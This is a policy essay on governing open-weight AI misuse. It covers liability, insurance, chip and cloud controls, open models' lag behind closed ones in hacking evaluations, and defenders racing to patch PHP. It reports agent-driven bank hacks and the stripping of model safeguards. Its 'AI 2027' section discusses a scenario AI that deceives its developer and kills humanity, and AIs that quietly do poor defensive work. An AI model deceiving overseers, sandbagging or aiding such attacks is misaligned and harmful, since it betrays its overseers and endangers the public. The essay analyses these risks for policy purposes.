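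The NCSC added that these attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but a bank can notice an intrusion without learning who is behind it. The agency also found that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It may therefore be more useful to make banks and other likely victims responsible for their own defences, as Buterin suggested for the owners of hacked devices, than to threaten attackers whom nobody can find.

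A series of attacks on South Korean banks, which came to light on September 30, 2026, shows how investigators can find an attacker and how little that may achieve. According to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026), the attacks hit at least seven financial institutions and reportedly exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool for automated security testing, with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as its main model. GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, and xAI's Grok 4.6 powered separate sessions of the coding tool Claude Code.

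The security company CrowdStrike found publicly accessible folders of session records on the attacker's servers and concluded from them that the suspect might be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). On October 8, Korean police were still trying to establish whether one person or an organised group was responsible, according to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). The motive was also unclear. Lee describes the suspect as financially motivated, while Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports that the records contained no specific plan to make money.

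CrowdStrike thought the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller rather than running it privately. So the best-documented recent attack with an open-weight model may have involved a hosted copy, and investigators made progress because the attacker was careless with files. Someone who ran the model at home and protected those files would have left much less evidence.

A provider that monitors its own service can stop misuse without anyone being arrested. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic could cut off the accounts involved, which no provider can do when the attacker runs a private copy of the weights.

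Prosecutors sometimes catch people who use open models privately. In 2024, in *United States v. Anderegg*, they accused a Wisconsin man of making thousands of sexual images of children with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Investigators learned of him because Instagram reported images he had allegedly sent to a teenage boy. In February 2025, a judge dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images at home, on First Amendment grounds, but let the charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. Prosecutors appealed. The case suggests that private users are most exposed when they contact a victim or share the results on a monitored service. It is weak evidence of how many are caught, since those who keep everything on their own machines are the least likely to appear in court.

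The harm that a poor criminal can do is growing. The House committees report that an American developer found Z AI's newest open-weight model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Removing the Chinese model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. In the formula, *H* rises with each better model while the criminal's assets stay the same, so damages deter him less and less relative to the harm.

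### Foreign states and people they shelter

Even if CrowdStrike has identified the right person, South Korea still has to bring that person to court. China's extradition law forbids handing over Chinese citizens. Hacking is also a crime in China, so China could choose to prosecute the suspect itself. A Korean bank could win a civil judgment against the suspect but might find no assets in Korea to seize.

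Foreign armed forces are even harder for courts to reach. IANS reports that the House committees examined Chinese military procurement records, including a July tender for a cyber training centre that required DeepSeek. Another project called for models from four Chinese developers to run on a network with no internet connection. No foreign court could inspect that network, and an American victim would have trouble proving that anyone had used it against him.

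Governments can still damage a foreign attacker's equipment. In August 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains belonging to QScan and QTRouter, two platforms that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against critical infrastructure in the United States. The court-approved seizure made attacks harder without requiring the attackers' arrest. It worked because the platforms depended on domain names that American authorities could take over, whereas a model running on a private machine does not need a domain name.

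### Compulsory insurance

A standard remedy for people who cannot pay for the harm they cause is to make them buy insurance, as most countries require of drivers. If a host has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, a fair premium is $500,000 a year. Without insurance, a host with only $5 million to lose would expect to pay $50,000 a year. With compulsory insurance, it will stay in business only if its service is worth the risk to other people.

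Whether insurance also makes the host careful depends on how well the insurer can observe the host's precautions. Shavell showed that if insurers can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly, compulsory cover leads people to take the right amount of care. Otherwise, a fully insured person has no financial reason to take care. An insurer can check whether a host verifies its customers and keeps records, but will find it harder to judge whether the staff investigate complaints properly. It should therefore leave the host to pay part of any loss.

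A regulator could instead require hosts to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out people whose expected harm is small. A chemical plant might have expected losses of $100,000 but could, with very bad luck, cause several million dollars of damage. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude firms that could easily afford the insurance premium. Shavell repeats the warning in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005). A high minimum for AI hosts would leave hosting to the largest companies, creating the concentration of power that many supporters of open weights want to prevent.

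Neither rule would work on a criminal with a private copy. He would not buy insurance, and insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate crimes. Police cannot see who is running a model at home, whereas they can stop an uninsured driver because cars have number plates and use public roads. A government that wanted every holder insured would first need a register of holders, so it would still have to restrict who may have the weights.

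Insurance can still help victims. Some American states have funds that pay people hit by uninsured drivers, and a levy on hosts and developers could support a similar fund for victims of AI-assisted crime. The fund would repay the pensioner who lost $40,000 even if nobody found the caller, but it would do nothing more to deter him or her.

### Download sites and traceable outputs

Governments could also require hosts and download sites to keep records and to remove models stripped of their safeguards. These duties could indirectly reach the illegal resellers the NCSC describes when they buy access from a legitimate host, because the host can look for accounts that behave like a resale business. Duties on hosts would not reach a reseller that runs an open model on its own machines.

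Removing a stripped model from the main download sites would deter casual users, although anyone with a copy could post it elsewhere. Download records would not identify a criminal on their own, because a popular model has millions of downloads a month. They could help confirm a suspect the police had already found, if he had downloaded the file himself under his real name.

Watermarking a model's outputs might make it easier to find someone who misuses the weights. A developer can, for example, make certain words slightly more common in the model's answers so that software can later recognise the pattern. A host can watermark everything it serves, but someone running his own copy can often switch the watermark off. Users of the original Stable Diffusion could do so by deleting a line of code. Researchers have tried to train watermarks into the weights themselves, but further fine-tuning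 can weaken these watermarks and rewriting the text can hide them.

Even a watermark that survived would identify the model, not the user, because every downloaded copy is the same. A developer could give each person a slightly different copy, but it would then have to register everyone who downloaded one. Two people could also compare their copies to look for differences.

### Making the developer pay

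Since the person who misuses a model is often impossible to find, some supporters of liability would hold the developer liable instead. Shavell thinks extending liability to someone else can be useful if that person has money and can control what the wrongdoer does. An open-weight developer may have plenty of money, but it has that control only before it releases the weights.

Developers are easier to sue. In November 2025, the High Court in London found Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, liable for limited trademark infringement because early versions of the model had reproduced Getty Images' watermarks. The court rejected Getty's argument that the weights were themselves an infringing copy. But that case concerned the developer's own use of pictures and trademarks. A claim against a developer over a stranger's crime would face the same causation problems as the pensioner's claim.

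If courts overcame those problems, liability would have the same effect as a ban on publishing the weights of some models, even though no legislature had voted for one. Suppose that a release would earn its developer $30 million in new business, give users $2 billion of benefits and cause $200 million of harm (these figures are also invented). A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $170 million by publishing, so it would keep the weights private, even though the public would have gained far more than it lost.

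The opposite answer is that developers can lower what they would owe by reducing the harm their models are expected to do. If the developer in the example filtered its training data and cut the expected harm to $20 million, it could publish and still make $10 million. Developers of most small models would owe little, because those models do little harm. Only a model that remained dangerous despite every precaution would stay private, and many supporters of open weights already accept that such a model should.

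I find the second answer convincing only if courts can estimate the harm reasonably well and let developers benefit from reducing it. A negligence rule could provide that benefit by protecting a developer from liability if it had tested its model against tampering and removed hazardous material from the training data. But if a court decided that reasonable care meant keeping the weights private, a negligence rule would also prevent publication.

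Dean Ball's proposal to shield developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse raises the same difficulty. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) lists monitoring how people use a model among the possible safeguards, but concedes that open-weight developers often cannot do it. If the private bodies that set the standards required monitoring, those developers would not get the shield, while their closed competitors could. Ball calls the solution unclear. He thought in 2025 that the benefits of the most capable open models probably outweighed the added risks, but that this might change.

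Strong liability would also affect the wrong developers most. A rich American company would hesitate to publish, while a start-up with few assets could publish the same model and declare bankruptcy if anyone sued. A Chinese laboratory might have little property in the United States, and Chinese courts have only occasionally enforced American judgments. Compulsory insurance could solve the problem for start-ups, because a developer would need an insurer's approval before release, but it would not stop a foreign laboratory that ignored the rule.

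Holding the developer liable for models that people have already downloaded could at least compensate victims. It could not make the people who have the weights more careful, because the developer would pay for any harm they caused.

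## How much controllable hardware a copied model needs

Chip controls don't depend on deterring anyone, but they can affect someone who has copied a model only if he needs chips that contain them. That depends mainly on the model's size and how many tasks he wants it to do at once.

### The memory rule

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in a machine's memory. A simple rule gives the space its weights take up:

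memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers have often published weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Users can round them to 8 or 4 bits, which makes the model smaller and usually only slightly worse. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte, so a model with one trillion parameters needs 500 GB. Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the model would need at least seven of them, and in practice a server of eight. A model with 9 billion parameters needs 4.5 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

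| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Fewest H100s at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 377 GB | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 117 GB | 59 GB | 1 |
| A small model | 9 billion | 9 GB | 4.5 GB | None (a laptop is enough) |

These figures cover only the weights. A running model also stores intermediate results for the text it has read and written, so it needs more memory for long documents and many simultaneous users. Someone running Kimi on H100s would probably want three servers, or 24 chips. Nvidia's newer B300 has more memory, 288 GB per chip, so one eight-chip server can hold Kimi with plenty to spare.

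AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so a server that can hold Kimi costs hundreds of thousands. Few individuals would buy one. GLM-5.3 is easier for individuals to run, because in 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 GB of memory for about $10,000. Enthusiasts soon used it to run DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters.

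A desktop can run many large models at a usable speed because they use only a small part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which take up 18.5 GB at 4 bits. The Mac Studio can read 819 GB from memory per second, so it can produce at most about 44 tokens per second (819 / 18.5). The real speed is lower, but still fast enough for one person to work with. Buterin's soft pause exempts consumer hardware, so it would not stop this computer from running the model.

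Running a smaller model takes little skill. Gomes points to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on consumer machines where no cloud company can monitor them. After Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 family in February 2026, compressed versions for local use soon circulated.

A given level of ability also needs less hardware over time. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheaper chips and competition between providers explain part of that fall, so memory needs have not fallen nearly as much. But smaller models have become much better, and a dangerous ability that needs a server today may later run on a desktop. A rule that covers only data-centre chips would then no longer affect people who misuse that ability.

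### From training a model to running thousands of agents

DeepSeek V3, which Buterin cited as an example of cheap training, is an old model, but its developer published unusually detailed figures for it. DeepSeek trained it for roughly 57 days on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, using about 2.8 million chip-hours.

DeepSeek also disclosed how much hardware it used to serve V3 and R1, which are the same size. On one day in early 2025, its service generated 168 billion tokens using an average of about 227 servers with eight chips each. That is about 8,600 tokens a second per server, including the servers that were processing users' messages. If an AI agent generates 20 tokens a second without stopping, one server can support about 430 agents, and 10,000 agents need about 190 chips.

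| Task with a model the size of DeepSeek V3 | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train it from the beginning | 2,048 | About 57 days |
| Fine-tune it on 10 million tokens | 8 | Less than an hour |
| Run it for one user | 5, or one large desktop | As long as the user likes |
| Run 10,000 agents at once | About 190 | As long as the user likes |

The fine-tuning estimate assumes the user keeps the weights at 4 bits and trains only a small set of added numbers, a common way to save memory. This fine-tuning takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which eight H100s would finish within an hour even at a tenth of their rated speed. Training the original model took more than a million times as much computation.

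The number of agents the hardware can run is less certain. Agents often read long files and logs, so each may need several times as much computing as a person chatting with DeepSeek did in 2025. But one copy of the weights can handle many conversations at once, so 10,000 agents don't need 10,000 copies. Someone who can afford the hardware for one copy of a very large model can run a fair number of agents on it at little extra cost.

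Of these four tasks, training is by far the easiest to detect with a hardware rule. A developer must connect thousands of chips for weeks, which would exceed a limit on cluster size and show up in a cloud company's records. Fine-tuning and running one copy look like the work researchers and small businesses do every day. Running ten thousand agents would be noticeable, but a customer using the 190 chips this requires may just be a medium-sized software company.

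The strictest proposal discussed so far, by Scher and colleagues, would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. That would cover the 10,000 agents. GLM-5.3 needs only five H100s, so a private copy would stay well under the limit. Kimi needs more memory than the 1,280 GB that 16 H100s have. But eleven of Nvidia's H200s, which each have 141 GB of memory and the same arithmetic speed as an H100, could hold Kimi and stay under the limit. A limit meant to stop people from running the largest models would therefore have to count memory as well as computing power.

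### Chips that are already in use

How quickly older, uncontrolled chips stop mattering depends on how fast the world adds to its stock of chips, and on whether their share of the total or their absolute number matters.

Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure covers only new sales, but the share of old chips depends on the total stock. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, also doubling about every nine months.

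Suppose, as in the soft pause calculation, that every new chip has controls and every old chip keeps running without them. If the total stock of chips doubles every nine months, the uncontrolled share after *t* months is 2^(−*t*/9). It falls to a half after nine months, a quarter after 18 months and a sixteenth after 36 months.

The result depends on the growth rate. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gave an earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022. At that pace, the uncontrolled share would fall to a quarter in about 14 months. If capacity only doubled each year, it would take two years. Many people worried about AI would welcome a slowdown in chip sales, but it would keep the old chips important for longer.

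The assumption that every new chip is controlled is much harder to satisfy. A rule that applied only to Nvidia would miss a lot of computing power. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. China's Huawei also makes AI chips, and the US government cannot order it to build in American controls.

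Even if everyone complied, the number of uncontrolled chips would stay the same while their share fell. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's stock in January 2026 had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. If that stock grows 2.6-fold during the year, it will equal about 39 million H100s by January 2027, enough to run 1.6 million copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 24 H100s per copy. The estimate covers data-centre chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so gaming computers and Mac Studios would add to it.

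For misuse of a copied model, the number of old chips matters more than their share of the world's total. A criminal who wants to run GLM-5.3 needs five old chips, whether old chips make up a quarter or a sixteenth of that total. The share matters for a race between large developers, because a laboratory with only old chips will fall behind one with new chips.

Old chips eventually fail, and companies replace them when newer ones do the same work with less electricity. But companies may sell the working chips they retire, which would move them from guarded data centres to smaller owners whom nobody is watching. Governments could buy or destroy retired chips, though they would have to outbid people who wanted to use them.

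*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to build new controls into all the leading chip designs. Uncontrolled chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the transition would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034. The estimate also depends on continued growth in computing power, and it covers only frontier development. A chip too slow to help train the best model of 2034 could still run every open-weight model published before then.

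Petrie and Aarne discuss faster options for existing hardware. A third party could replace the part that connects a chip to its network with one that also checks the chip's work, but an attacker may find it easier to separate an added part from the chip than to disable one built into it. Another option is to add expiring licences through a firmware update. Many devices accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, but an attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes make it accept forged firmware by disturbing its voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature.

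These options suit large data centres better than private owners. A government can order a cloud company to update its old chips and send inspectors to check whether it did, but it cannot do the same for a server in somebody's garage.

### Renting the hardware

Many people who want to run a large model will rent chips by the hour. If a chip costs $3 an hour, almost any criminal group could afford an eight-chip server at $24 an hour. But customers have to open an account and pay, which gives the cloud company a chance to identify them. Identity checks work with both old and new chips, so governments could introduce them without waiting for new hardware.

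A company that rents out bare machines sees much less than a host that serves a model. It knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but it normally can't tell a hospital's medical assistant from a model that writes malicious software unless it looks inside the customer's machine. Confidential computing is designed to prevent the company from looking inside.

For several years, the US government has tried to use this chokepoint. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) announced a plan to make cloud companies help detect foreign hackers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains that American companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers, and that the companies would also have had to report certain foreign training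 runs. Officials would not have learned from these reports that someone was running a copy of an existing model, because that requires no training.

In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

In November the department issued a new rule that restricts rented chips in another way. It requires a licence for the chips themselves when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic.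 An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as a single network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work between sites.

The rule also applies to data centres that already serve such customers, which have 90 days to get a licence, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

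A threshold of 760 H100s makes sense for slowing down Chinese developers. Training a model like DeepSeek V3 on that many chips would take about five months, and training a leading model of late 2026 would take much longer. But the same chips could hold about 30 copies of Kimi, with room left to run them. They could also run 10,000 agents on a model the size of DeepSeek V3, even if each agent needed three or four times as much computing as in the earlier estimate. The rule also applies only to companies from particular countries, so it would not affect an American or Brazilian criminal, however many chips he rented.

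The November rule also formally deleted the Biden administration's export category for AI model weights. American export law has therefore moved from controlling weights to controlling the computers that run them, and these controls apply at a scale far above what one copy of a model needs.

### The Cloud Security Act

The *Cloud Security Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would make it easier for cloud companies to report suspicious customers to the government. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's committee on China, introduced it in late June, and it went to the Judiciary Committee.

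The bill addresses an obstacle in a 1986 privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars cloud companies from giving customers' files or records to the government without a warrant, subpoena or court order. The law has exceptions, such as when someone's life is in danger, but they may not cover a company that merely suspects a customer of evading export controls. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), the bill would let companies tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

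Reporting would be voluntary. Moolenaar said in the same announcement that the bill would "require" cloud companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities, but this fits poorly with the announcement's description of the bill. It fits better with a draft Gottheimer had prepared in January, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). That draft would have required the Commerce Department to make companies verify their foreign customers and notify the intelligence agencies about any linked to certain foreign entities. If officials found that such a customer was using the service for cyberattacks, the department would have had to ban that customer.

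The January draft would have been more useful against misuse, because it did not depend on a company's willingness to report its paying customers. It also mentioned cyberattacks directly, whereas the announcement of the June bill is mostly about Chinese access to chips for training. But mandatory checks cost money and expose many innocent customers to scrutiny, and a company that has to look for suspicious behaviour may start reading private data. Congress could compromise by following American law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online companies to report such material when they find it but not to search for it. Cloud companies would then have to report clear evidence of an attack, but not inspect every customer's work.

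Neither version would cover domestic criminals, since both concern foreign customers. A foreign attacker could use a stolen account, pay an American to open one, or go to a provider outside American control. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for everywhere else. American companies run some of the data centres elsewhere, but 18% is still far more than enough for someone who needs one server.

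The American share makes large operations easier to detect. Someone who wants thousands of chips has few places to rent them, and most of those places are in the United States or belong to companies that depend on American suppliers. Identity checks on large rentals could therefore work quite well even if a few countries refused to cooperate.

### Whether serious misuse needs many copies

Supporters of hardware controls can accept all this and reply that one copy on a desktop is not the main danger. They think the worst misuse would need thousands of agents working at once, for example to attack many hospitals and power companies on the same day before any of them could warn the others. Someone attempting that would need many chips, so a chip seller or cloud company would be more likely to notice them.

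The reply has some merit. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If chips stay scarce, a criminal who wants hundreds of them for a month will have to pay a high price and compete with established customers. A limit on scale could also catch illegal resellers that run open models on their own machines, because they need more machines as they gain customers.

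How much scale matters depends on the type of harm. A fraudster who wants to hold 10,000 telephone conversations at once needs computing power for each one. Someone who wants advice on making a biological weapon may need only one conversation, and the remaining obstacles are in the laboratory. A limit on the number of agents would therefore probably do very little to prevent biological attacks, the danger that worries Amodei most.

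Hacking falls somewhere in between. Bogaart and colleagues also describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying published fixes that had not yet reached users. At $3 per chip-hour, $1,000 would rent an eight-chip server for about 42 hours. The attacker could then use the same attack on any number of people who had not updated their browsers, without running the model again. Firefox has more than 200 million users, so the amount of AI computing used to build an attack can be a poor guide to how many people it harms.

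A fixed limit would also become weaker over time. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. If that continued, a limit that allows 10,000 agents today would allow about 31,000 in two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time they did, more ordinary businesses would need permission.

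There is no good public evidence from 2026 about the hardware that criminals used to run open-weight models in real attacks. Britain's NCSC did not specify where attackers ran their models, and the suspect in the South Korean bank attacks probably relied on a reseller's chips. Until investigators record where an attacker's model ran and how much computing power it used, nobody can say whether a limit of 16 chips, or of 760, would have prevented any attack.

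## Whether controlling future models is enough

Pauses and capability thresholds mainly affect models that developers have not yet published. How much these measures help depends on how dangerous existing copies are and on what defenders do with the extra time. A delay of a few months may be enough if software companies and hospitals can protect themselves before open models become capable of a new kind of attack, but otherwise it only postpones the harm.

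### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published the most careful estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws in software or figuring out how a program works without its source code. The easiest need some technical background, and the hardest usually need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

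The higher figure comes from "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model attacks in many steps without human help. On a range called The Last Ones, an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. When a model gets stuck, the researchers also can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. They think they slightly underestimated the open models, since they made no special effort to maximize their performance. Refusals were barely a problem; DeepSeek V4-Pro turned down a few tasks, and the researchers asked again.

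Other estimates are similar:

| Measure | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined hacking score | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability since January 2026 | Best open models | 4 months on average |

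The hacking score comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, published in October, and the general figure comes from Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general, though the two measures are too different for a precise comparison. AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, so open models may not be four to seven months behind in biology.

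A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI calculated in February that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of *m* months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(*m*/4.7) times as long, which is 1.8 times for four months and 2.8 times for seven. Newer closed models have exceeded the trend, so the difference may now be larger.

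Open models are already good enough for some crimes. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the best closed models. But the news site TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The two agencies concluded that, once given access to a network, Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own.

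Open models are also much cheaper to run. A long attempt on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the weaker model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

### When an open model might match GPT-6.2 Astra

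On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier ranges but not into this one, and experts had reviewed the security design. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of about $168, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 of its attempts that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released by OpenAI in July, failed every time.

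The models had some advantages over a real attacker. A setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. No security staff were watching, so the result doesn't show whether the models could stay hidden on a real network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, is somewhat encouraging for defenders. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of tasks that involved evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not break into fully hardened targets.

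AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result does not show what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do. It is a better guide to what criminals could do if somebody published equally capable weights, because they could remove the safeguards themselves.

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one would match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. A ten-month lag, the top of AISI's range for 2025, would push that to mid-September. An open model could match GPT-6 Astra sooner, since that model came out earlier. These dates are inferred from past lags and are not AISI forecasts.

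The lag between open and closed models might not hold. In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. If the House committees are right that Z AI's newest model is about as good at building complete attacks as Claude Mythos Preview, one of the closed models behind that jump, open models have since come close to repeating it.

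Open models may have a harder time matching closed models on long operations. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 had begun to solve long attack scenarios only months after closed models first did, but that the best closed models were still much more reliable. Zero Energy tests this kind of sustained work, so an open model that solves it once may appear well before one that solves it every time. The earlier model would be enough for a criminal who can make several attempts.

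### The argument over "AI 2027"

The value of a few months' lead was already in dispute in 2025. That April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario about the arrival of superintelligent AI. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI that deceives the company. In one of the two endings, the AI kills humanity, starting with a biological weapon.

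Buterin replied in July. He granted much of the scenario for the sake of argument but objected that it gave the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improved. If the strongest AI could cover the world in factories by 2030, he wrote, the second strongest could "install a bunch of sensors and lamps and filters in our buildings". He wanted defences that "armor the sheep", making everyone harder to hurt, so that nobody has to rely on one powerful authority to hunt down every attacker. He acknowledged that his argument was stronger if superintelligence took longer to arrive.

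Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that good preparation could defeat any particular method of attack. But he thought AI would improve so quickly at that stage that a defender six months behind would probably lose. The stronger AI could sabotage the defender's countermeasures or find a method the defender had not considered. He would have been more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an AI that people could trust. But he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

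Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, answered that a six-month lag seemed acceptable because building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years. An AI that is six months ahead still needs factories, robots and weapons before it can defeat everyone else, and defenders can build them meanwhile. Davidson therefore saw Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge all advanced AI work into a single project.

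Davidson's reply works only if somebody else has an AI that is capable and trustworthy. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to merge or crush their rivals, and another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that the defensive technology would then come from the same AIs that people needed protection from. These AIs could quietly do poor work on whatever might stop them. Davidson suggested comparing an AI's 50 best ideas for defence with a list from human experts, since a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what counted as a suspicious omission.

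Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, objected that people tend not to build defences in advance, even when they could. He noted that governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after Covid-19.

Buterin may still be right about open weights. Kokotajlo agreed with him that treating open-source AI as bad becomes riskier if defence depends on many people having capable systems. The two were also discussing a single superintelligence that attacks everyone else, whereas a criminal with a downloaded model starts four to seven months behind the best-equipped defenders in hacking, since they have access to closed models.

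This reverses the practical effect of both arguments. If Kokotajlo is right that six months is a decisive lead, defenders with that lead should be able to beat criminals who use open models. That is encouraging for computer security, where defenders mostly change software. But if Davidson is right that physical construction takes years, six months is too short for defenders to finish anything they have to build, which is discouraging for biology.

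### The race to repair PHP

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, show how quickly defenders can act and where they are slow. In early August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to take over computers that run PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes how a small group then spent about ten weeks repairing PHP in secret, changing around 200 files and adding more than 10,000 lines of code.

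The secret leaked on October 20, when identification numbers for the flaws appeared on forums and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack. The next morning another company, Chainguard, published software containing the fix. PHP's developers released their official updates the same day.

Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But by the time the updates came out, defenders were only slightly ahead of attackers, or perhaps behind them. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dated the first known attempt to use the flaws to October 17, four days before the updates, and said that activity became widespread soon after the updates were released. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), website operators spent the day trying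 to find out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and whether it had worked.

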